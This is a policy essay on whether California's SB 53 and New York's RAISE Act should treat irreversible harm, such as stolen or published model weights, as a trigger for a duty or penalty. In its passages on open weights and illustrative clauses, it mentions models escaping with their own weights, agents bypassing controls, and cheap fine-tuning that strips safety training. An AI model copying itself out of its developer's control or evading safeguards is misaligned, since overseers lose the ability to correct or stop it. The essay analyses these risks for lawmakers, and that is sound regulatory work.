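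The choice of units is another difficulty. If a legislature measures seriousness in deaths and dollars, a loss like that of the wild lily will not meet the threshold, however low the legislature sets it.

Every death is permanent, so an irreversible-harm trigger set at five deaths would in practice lower the existing threshold from 50 deaths to five. That might be good policy, but its supporters should argue for it openly as a lower casualty threshold. For the trigger to cover harms that the casualty threshold misses, deaths have to count only toward the existing threshold. Other losses need units that suit them, such as the number of surviving plants, which New South Wales uses.

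The floor also cannot depend only on damage that has already happened, because it would then exclude the theft of model weights until someone was hurt, as SB 53 does now.

The trigger needs a floor, because otherwise it would cover trivial losses. But a floor solves less than its supporters hope, because someone still has to decide what has no substitute and how to measure it.

### When nobody can pay, or nobody can sue

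A skeptic might say that no trigger is needed because courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause. If damages equal the harm, a company has a financial incentive to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth. If a developer worth $2 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the danger would prevent expected harm worth ten times its price, but the developer would be worse off for buying it.

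Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has built a theory of AI liability around this problem. In an essay for Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he called such harm practically non-compensable. The category also includes human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, which would leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the case.

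In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to collect in advance some of the money that courts could not collect after a catastrophe. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that they would apply to near misses, meaning cases of modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. Suppose that of every 100 failures of a certain kind, 99 cause $10 million of damage each and one causes $50 billion of uncollectable damage. A court could add a share of the $50 billion, about $505 million, to each of the 99 smaller cases. The developer would then pay $515 million for a $10 million accident and would have a strong reason to prevent the next one.

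By February 2026, Weil's framework also included strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it was not careless. The compulsory insurance increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung consider liability useful but secondary, a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming, and that different rules in different states would hurt small developers. Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability*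 that the federal moratorium Frazier favored would leave a vacuum where accountability was beginning to develop.

Weil's concessions are more damaging than either criticism. His scheme depends on warning shots, which are smaller accidents that come before the large one. In another post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make a leading lab pay if its progress drives rivals to hurry and cut corners. In an online discussion, he agreed that the prospect of punitive damages could lead companies to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. His remedy is for courts to award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. That is sensible,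 but it requires a court to decide how two very uncertain risks are connected.

All this is a good argument for regulating AI before a disaster happens. It is less clear that it supports an irreversibility trigger, because harm can be too large to compensate without being irreversible. A $100 billion blackout could bankrupt the developer responsible even if engineers repaired every cable. The bankruptcy argument depends on the size of the harm, so it mainly supports thresholds like those the states already have. If anything, it suggests that a threshold should depend on what a particular developer could pay, since a $900 million loss would ruin many companies but is below SB 53's figure.

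The argument does support a separate trigger in two situations. One is the permanent loss of something nobody owns. The wild lily had no owner, so unless a statute gives someone the right to sue, there may be no lawsuit over its loss, however much people valued it. The other is an irreversible step that has not yet injured anyone. Punitive damages require a victim with a claim, and the public has no such claim on the day thieves copy a model's weights. By the time there is a victim, the developer can no longer retrieve the copies.

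### Gradual loss of human control

Some writers on AI worry less about a single disaster than about a long series of changes that becomes irreversible. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI supplies more of the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, who could permanently lose their influence over them even if no AI model rebels. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

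Both arguments are about possible futures, and neither has an example of a country where it has happened. A critic could reply that voters and legislatures keep their formal powers and can use them as soon as they dislike the results. The disagreement is largely about whether those powers would still work once nobody needed the people who hold them.

SB 53 covers neither process, most obviously because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. Removing that rule would help with some of what Kasirzadeh describes. If one developer's models, acting without supervision, carried out 40 cyberattacks that each did $30 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total would exceed the threshold. Removing the rule would help less if the harm came from many companies. If five developers were equally responsible for the same damage, each would account for $240 million, and none would have caused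 a catastrophe under the law.

Removing the rule would make almost no difference for the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. A tax agency might, for example, hand its assessments to an AI system and let go of 4,000 assessors over 10 years. By the end, no one at the agency could check the system's work, and training replacements would take many years. But there would be no casualties and no damaged or stolen property, so it wouldn't matter whether the law adds up such harms. The system also wouldn't have committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, because the agency chose every step.

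An irreversibility trigger looks like a better fit, since permanence is what worries these writers, but it is hard to identify the act that should set it off. Dismissing the first or second assessor is easy to reverse. As dismissals continue, the loss becomes permanent, but probably not on a date that anyone could name. The agency also makes these decisions, while the statutes put their duties on developers, who may not know how many assessors are left.

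Pols and Romijn still give a reason to act early. Irreversible harm often leaves a community less able to resist or recover from the next harm, so a series of losses can speed up. That supports watching for specific steps that remove a means of recovery, such as closing the last office that can do the work by hand. A government could require its own agencies to do this without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

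Kasirzadeh's account is therefore a fairly good reason to drop the single-incident rule, whatever a legislature decides about irreversibility. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to take irreversibility seriously, but a weak reason to put it in a statute about frontier model developers.

### The case for numbers

A defender of the present thresholds can accept most of these arguments and still object to the word "irreversible" in a statute. With a numerical threshold, a company knows in advance what the law covers. It is also easy to prove that the threshold has been met, because a coroner can count the dead, whereas experts may argue for years about whether a marsh will recover. And numerical thresholds leave officials less discretion, which protects companies from hostile regulators and the public from regulators who are too friendly with the industry.

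Sunstein gives the last point some support, although most of his essay is about the value of flexibility. He notes that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, and he calls this benefit precommitment value. A legislature that fixes a threshold at 50 people limits the discretion of later officials, who might otherwise give in to lobbying whenever a popular product is at stake.

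Vague wording can also leave a rule with no effect. Tollefson's chapter in Ingelson describes a British Columbia water license dispute in which an appeal board declined to apply the precautionary principle, partly because the principle has several versions and the statute didn't show which to use. Tollefson, who wants courts to take the principle seriously, warns that treating it as mere common sense gives them little guidance. A developer might therefore accept vague wording in a rule it would otherwise have resisted.

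These are strong points, but the American thresholds have fewer of these advantages than their figures suggest. Before an accident, a company has to compare the threshold with a forecast. If its engineers expect between 30 and 80 deaths, they can't tell whether a threshold of 50 deaths applies. After an accident the count is more certain, but several of the cases in the previous section depended on words such as "incident" and "serious injury", which the statute leaves undefined. A fixed number can also encourage a company to organize its operations so that each possible accident stays just below it.

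A rule about irreversible loss can include numbers, such as a count of surviving plants or the years a repair will take. Someone must still decide which things are worth protecting, but SB 53 also depends on a choice of that kind, because it counts property damage and leaves out lost income.

An unclear threshold is also much less of a problem for a duty to report than for a ban or a prison sentence. Suppose each report costs a company $50,000 in staff time, and one report in 1,000 lets officials prevent $100 million of harm. The average report then prevents $100,000 of harm, twice what it costs. If only one in 10,000 were useful, the duty would cost five times what it saved.

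A statute can name some irreversible events as triggers without setting a number or requiring a judgment about seriousness. Investigators can often establish whether someone copied a model's weights as firmly as a coroner can establish that 51 people died, and usually much sooner. A rule that named the event would give companies as much notice as a casualty threshold does, and it would apply while there was still time to prevent the deaths.

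## How to draft an irreversibility trigger for an AI statute

Anyone drafting an irreversibility trigger has to decide what must be irreversible, what the law should preserve, how to measure permanence, how to combine it with severity, how likely the harm must be, and what legal consequence follows. It helps to make these choices in roughly that order, but the legal consequence should influence all the others, because wording that is good enough for a duty to report may be far too loose for a ban.

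### The harm or the act

A trigger can depend on an irreversible harm, such as the extinction of a species, or on an irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights. Either can happen without the other. If a model on a company's own servers helps to wipe out a species, the company can switch off the model but can't bring back the species. If a company publishes the weights of a model that is no more dangerous than a search engine, nobody is worse off, even though the company can't retrieve the copies.

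A rule triggered by harm can cover losses the drafters never imagined. But someone has to predict the loss for the rule to apply in time, because the law can do little once the loss has happened. A rule triggered by an act needs no such prediction. For example, a security team can often establish that a file left the company's servers without knowing what anyone will do with it. But such a rule also covers harmless acts, and it misses permanent losses caused by a model that the developer could have switched off at any time.

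An act is a better trigger than harm for a report or a check before release, because those duties need a definite starting point. Harm works better for a risk assessment, which requires a company to consider consequences anyway.

A drafter could start by splitting the definition of "deploy" into releases that a developer can withdraw and releases that it can't. Neither California nor New York now makes this distinction. California's SB 53, in the text on AGORA, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company that lets customers chat with its model and one that posts the weights for download have both deployed a model under this definition, and they owe the same disclosures.

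### A list or a general standard

A general standard, such as "anything of lasting public value", would cover a new kind of loss without an amendment, but a developer couldn't tell whether it included a language archive or a stretch of wild coast. A list gives developers much clearer notice of what the statute covers. It might include control over model weights, wild species, the only copies of important records, and the confidentiality of messages that people have already sent. But lists go out of date, and a legislature writing one in 2015 probably wouldn't have thought of model weights.

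New South Wales combines a published list of species with principles that cover unlisted ones. An AI statute could do the same for losses and attach a lighter duty to unlisted losses, which are defined more vaguely. For example, a developer might have to assess and report a listed loss, but only report an unlisted one that it reasonably believes to be serious and permanent.

### How to measure permanence

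Recovery time is the easiest measure to write down. If the law sets a period of 25 years, a substation that takes three years to rebuild is recoverable, but a woodland of 200-year-old trees is not. The law must also specify which means of recovery count. Botanists with seeds in a freezer might restore a plant species in five years, but they could never do it without the seeds. Counting only methods that exist on the day of the loss is safer, because otherwise a developer could argue that some future AI system will find a way to undo almost anything.

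Recovery cost is harder to use. Setting a fixed sum would again measure the size of the harm. Comparing the cost of repair with the value of what was lost would require a price for things that have no market price. Even when there is a market price, it can be a poor guide. Suppose a poisoned marsh would sell for $1 million and cost $40 million to restore. The repair would cost 40 times the price of the land, but an AI developer with $10 billion in revenue could afford it. Cost probably works best as a limit on which recovery methods count, so that a developer can't call a loss reversible because of a technique that nobody would pay for.

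Tests based on time or cost can give the wrong answer if the statute doesn't also account for substitutes. If an AI agent destroys the only keys to $150 million worth of bitcoin, nobody can ever recover those coins, but the owner can use the compensation to buy identical ones. The recordings in the language archive are just as unrecoverable, and no other recordings could replace them. People can disagree about whether a substitute is adequate, which is a good reason to combine this test with a fixed period.

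### "Or", "and", or a lower floor

Joining irreversibility to the present thresholds with "and" would narrow the law. It would no longer cover the $1.2 billion pipeline attack, because engineers reversed the damage by replacing the compressors. Using "or" without further limits would broaden the law and make companies study every permanent loss, even one customer's deleted photographs.

The remaining option is to use "or" and set a lower numerical floor for irreversible harm. The law would keep its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and also cover irreversible property losses above, say, $100 million. For the reasons in the previous section, deaths and injuries should count only toward the existing 50-person threshold, and losses without a price need their own unit of measurement.

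No argument shows that the floor should be a tenth of the ordinary threshold rather than a fifth or a twentieth, but Seveso III is a precedent for a large difference, since it requires 20 times as much damage to widespread habitat as to protected habitat. Legislators could also list ten losses they want to include and ten they want to exclude, then look for a figure that separates them. That would still be a political choice, but it would have more reasoning behind it than the record contains for the figure of 50 people.

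### How likely, and who has to prove it

SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk. A drafter could keep those words for irreversible harm, or lower the standard to a threat with a credible scientific basis, which is closer to *Telstra*. The lower standard would be too low for a ban, but it makes sense for requiring an assessment, because a company often has to study a danger before it can say whether the danger is material.

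A statute could require the state to show a credible threat and then require the developer to show that it could reverse the step in question. A developer that couldn't do so would owe the additional duties. Separating the two questions makes the burden of proof easier to assign. As Schuijers points out, a developer can hardly prove that a poorly understood risk is negligible, but it can prove that it is able to undo something. For example, it can switch off a hosted model in front of an inspector or restore a deleted database from a backup.

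The law also has to specify how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred before the reporting deadline starts to run. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. Under the New York State Senate text, the 72 hours can begin once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York rule is better for stolen weights. After a break-in, a company may be able to tell from its logs that 600 gigabytes left the network, but not what the files were. If it waits until it is certain, it could take months to report.

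### What the trigger sets off

The possible consequences range from a report to a ban, and mistakes become more expensive as the consequences get heavier.

| Consequence | What a mistake costs | Wording it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the state | Staff time | A named event, or a reasonable belief that a loss is permanent |
| Written assessment | Some expert work | A general standard with examples |
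| Outside review | Fees, delay and access to company secrets | A defined class of models or releases |
| Staged release | Months of lost sales and use | A named act and a test that ends each stage |
| Ban | The whole value of a harmless product | A named act, a measurable danger and a right of appeal |

Precise wording is worth far more in a clause that bans release than in one that requires an assessment. Suppose a vague clause covers ten releases a year, only one of which is dangerous. If the clause requires a $300,000 assessment, wrongly covering the nine harmless releases costs $2.7 million. If it bans release, and each harmless model would have been worth $200 million, the cost is $1.8 billion. Better wording that cut the nine mistakes to one would save $2.4 million under the assessment rule and $1.6 billion under the ban.

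A company that disagrees with a reporting duty will often file the report anyway, because filing costs less than a lawsuit, but a company facing a ban will contest the wording of the law. If the power to ban is vague, an official can also use it against companies the government dislikes. Reports and assessments give officials examples they can use later to write a more precise rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). It said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws because the consequences of imprecision are less severe. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act as passed would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she negotiated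 removed the Act's ban on release.

Light duties such as reporting don't stop dangerous activity, and California and New York are now considering stronger powers. The California Governor's November 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill would have state-licensed examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and let the Attorney General seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

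A developer can obey a shutdown order for a model on its own servers, but not for copies on thousands of other people's computers. If California adopts the recommendation, every theft or publication of weights will put a model partly beyond the state's new power. That is a reason for the loss of control itself to trigger at least a light duty.

### Publishing weights on purpose

Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, is the clearest example of an irreversible act in AI. It also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can examine and modify the model instead of only seeing its answers. Permanence also helps users, because a business can lose a hosted model when the developer withdraws it but can keep using a copy it has downloaded.

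A developer keeps little control over a model after sharing its weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about two weeks copies were circulating publicly. People with access to a model's weights can also remove its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had spent under $200 to remove most of a model's refusals to answer harmful requests.

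Some early fears, however, proved exaggerated. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for about nine months while it released smaller versions. When it released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring.

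A developer can also test for the worst case before it publishes a model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3 and added little to what other open models could already do in biology. OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside reviewer could run the same kind of test.

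All this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the reassuring findings may not carry over. But they count against treating every open release as a potential catastrophe. The useful comparison is between a model's dangerous abilities and those of models anyone can already download, because a release that adds nothing to those abilities is irreversible but does no harm.

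A small change to the existing laws would fit this evidence. Both states require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Simultaneous publication is tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model if a reader finds a mistake. With open weights, people may download copies that the developer can't recall before anyone has had time to read the assessment. Requiring the summary 30 days before the weights are released would give outsiders time to object, though it would delay the release by a month. The rule would apply only to frontier models, and a drafter could exempt any that added little to the dangers of existing open models.

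### Two model clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations. They come from no statute or bill. The first would add an event to the list of critical safety incidents in SB 53 or the RAISE Act as amended:

> **Illustration A.** "Critical safety incident" also includes loss of control over the model weights of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured. A frontier developer loses control over model weights if a person it has not authorized obtains a usable copy, or if the model places a usable copy on a system outside the developer's control. Intentional publication by the developer is not a loss of control.

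The second would add to the definition of catastrophic risk:

> **Illustration B.** "Catastrophic risk" also includes a foreseeable and material risk of irreversible harm from a single incident that involves conduct listed in this definition, if the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model would materially contribute to that harm. "Irreversible harm" means the loss of either of the following, if it has no adequate substitute and nobody could substantially restore it within 25 years by reasonably available means: (1) property worth more than $100 million or (2) the last wild population of a species.

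Illustration A has a close precedent in the RAISE Act as passed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act's list of incidents also covered the inadvertent release or escape of weights. Illustration A omits the act's requirement of a demonstrably increased risk, because a developer can usually confirm the copying sooner than it can assess the risk. This omission will lead to some unnecessary reports. The word "usable" excludes the theft of only 5 percent of a model, or of an encrypted file without its key.

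In California, a drafter would have to make each change twice, because SB 53 defines both terms once for developers' duties and again, in the Labor Code, for whistleblowers. If legislators added Illustration B only to the first definition, a safety employee who reported a danger of irreversible harm might have to rely on another ground for protection.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but both states can fine only large frontier developers for failing to do so. A frontier model's weights are just as hard to retrieve when they are stolen from a smaller developer, so Illustration A would need a fine for smaller developers too, probably a lower one.

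### The clauses applied to the seven cases

The table keeps the earlier assumption that the developer could have foreseen the risk and materially contributed to it.

| Case | SB 53 now | With Illustration A | With Illustration B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $1.2 billion cyberattack, all repaired | Catastrophic | No change | No change |
| 2. Only copy of a $200 million archive | Not covered | No change | Catastrophic, so also reportable |
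| 3. Stolen model weights, nobody hurt | Not covered | Reportable | No change |
| 4. Forty deaths in one incident | Reportable | No change | No change |
| 5. Sixty deaths, one at a time | Each probably reportable | No change | No change |
| 6. Extinct wild plant | Not covered | No change | Still not covered |
| 7. Published cryptographic weaknesses | Not covered | No change | Still not covered |

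Each clause adds one case. This is a modest gain, but it also means that neither clause covers unrelated cases.

Illustration A makes the theft in case 3 reportable while the police may still be able to find some of the copies. It would also require a report if anyone could already download an equally capable model, which would be pointless, and if an engineer sent the weights to the wrong contractor, even if the contractor deleted them within the hour. These last two reports would be short, and an official could close each file in an afternoon.

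Illustration B covers the archive because the listed conduct already includes an unsupervised cyberattack, the insurer's valuation exceeds $100 million, and no other recordings exist. A developer could fairly complain that it owes this duty only because the archive never made a backup. The clause would also cover an agent that bypassed a museum's controls and ruined a single painting worth $120 million. That result is wrong, because most people would call the loss a matter for the museum's insurer. Limiting the first kind of loss to property "of public or historical importance" would exclude some private treasures, but it would make the clause vaguer.

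The wording could also treat damage to the developer's own business as a catastrophe for the public. "Property" in SB 53 includes intangible property, which would seem to include trade secrets. If a model escaped with its own weights, the developer might permanently lose a secret worth far more than $100 million. Excluding the developer's property from Illustration B would fix this, and Illustration A would still require a report of the escape.

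The lily in case 6 shows that lowering the floor isn't always enough. Its extinction meets the definition of irreversible harm, but nothing the model did is on the list of conduct. A legislature would have to add a fourth kind of conduct, such as expert-level help in designing an organism that spreads by itself. That would also cover useful work. Some scientists hope to suppress malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. If the gene drive drove the mosquitoes to extinction, that would count as irreversible harm. A duty to assess that risk seems reasonable, but an automatic ban could lead to many deaths from malaria.

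Case 7 would need even more new wording, because the list of losses doesn't include the confidentiality of old messages and the people publishing the method would be human researchers. A legislature could add confidentiality to the list, perhaps measured by the number of people exposed, but a law that restrained researchers from publishing their findings would face serious free-speech objections. Rules on keeping dangerous research secret probably belong in a different statute.

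### How such a clause fails

Legislators can't predict how companies will read a new clause, so it helps to decide early what would count as evidence that the clause is working badly.

| Failure | How it would show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| It covers everything | Hundreds of near-identical reports that officials close without a question | Raise the floor, or strengthen the test for substitutes |
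| It covers nothing | No reports in a year when journalists or courts document losses that seem to qualify | Name more events, or lower the standard of belief |
| It deters open release of harmless models | Developers stop publishing weights although their own tests find little danger | Exempt models that add little to the abilities of existing open ones |
| It invites strategic claims of reversibility | Untested recovery plans, and estimates that cluster just below 25 years | Require proof of recovery before the claim counts |

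A year without reports from developers could mean that nothing went wrong or that they failed to report incidents. Both states require a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so officials can compare those reports with the companies' filings. If security researchers report eight thefts of model weights and the developers report none, someone has misread or ignored the clause.

Deterrence is harder to see because developers don't report the models they choose not to publish, and they also keep weights private for commercial reasons. A better sign would be a cluster of open models trained with slightly fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26.

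The last failure deserves the most attention because a single claim of reversibility could remove an entire duty. A company might say that it could restore a database from backups it has never tested, or that a seed bank holds a plant whose seeds died years ago. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an engineer's overconfident claim might well qualify. The clause should therefore require a successful trial of the recovery method, or at least an outside expert's confirmation that it would work.

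### Who could change the law in California

The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law doesn't require it to address the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", though nothing prohibits it from commenting on them. The Legislature would have to enact any change.

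SB 1047 provided for a state agency to revise by regulation which models the bill covered, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an early draft of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer". Both powers covered who had to comply but not the kind of harm the law addressed.

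The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has a narrow power to designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and developers can then choose to comply with that law instead. If Congress made every theft of weights reportable, the office could designate the federal rule, but a company that preferred California's narrower list could keep to that.

SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not extend its precautionary ordinance to that subject. The city might argue that it can still regulate permanent losses below the state's thresholds because they aren't "catastrophic risks", but a developer would contest this.

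That leaves the Legislature, which has an opportunity to act because the governor's November recommendations already propose expanding incident reporting. Illustration A would fit in a bill to expand it, but Illustration B would need a sponsor willing to reopen the definition of catastrophic risk.

### How far New York's rulemaking power reaches

New York lets its officials recommend broader changes. From January 2028, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act, including to both harm definitions. The office is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was appointed only in September.

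The office can also make rules, and DWT calls this authority broad, in contrast to California's. Under the statute, the office may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. Examples include reporting information after a critical safety incident and sending companies' safety frameworks to the office.

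A rule that rewrote "catastrophic risk" to include irreversible harm would almost certainly go too far, because the legislature defined the term in detail and the power to implement a definition doesn't include replacing it. New York's highest court enforced this kind of limit in 2014 when it struck down New York City's cap on the size of sugary drinks, ruling that the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers.

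It is less clear whether the office could require notice of stolen weights. Its power extends to "additional" reporting, and the list of examples is expressly not exhaustive. Large developers must already describe how they protect unreleased weights, so the office could argue that it needs to know when that protection fails. But lawmakers dropped the 2025 version's duty to report thefts that had hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that they considered early notice and rejected it. The office's power is also worded as "may consider", which is weaker than "may require".

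The office would have the best chance if it left the definition of critical safety incident unchanged and created a separate, confidential notice requirement for large developers. Even then, it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for ignoring the requirement. The statute's fines apply to failing to transmit a document required "under this article", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a document required only by a rule.

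The legislature could settle the matter by adding Illustration A to RAISE Act 2.0, which its sponsors introduced at the end of October 2026. StateScoop reports that the bill would already require companies to report significant increases in model risk within 72 hours. A developer might argue that this requirement doesn't cover theft, because theft doesn't make the model more capable. Explicitly naming the loss of weights would remove that doubt.
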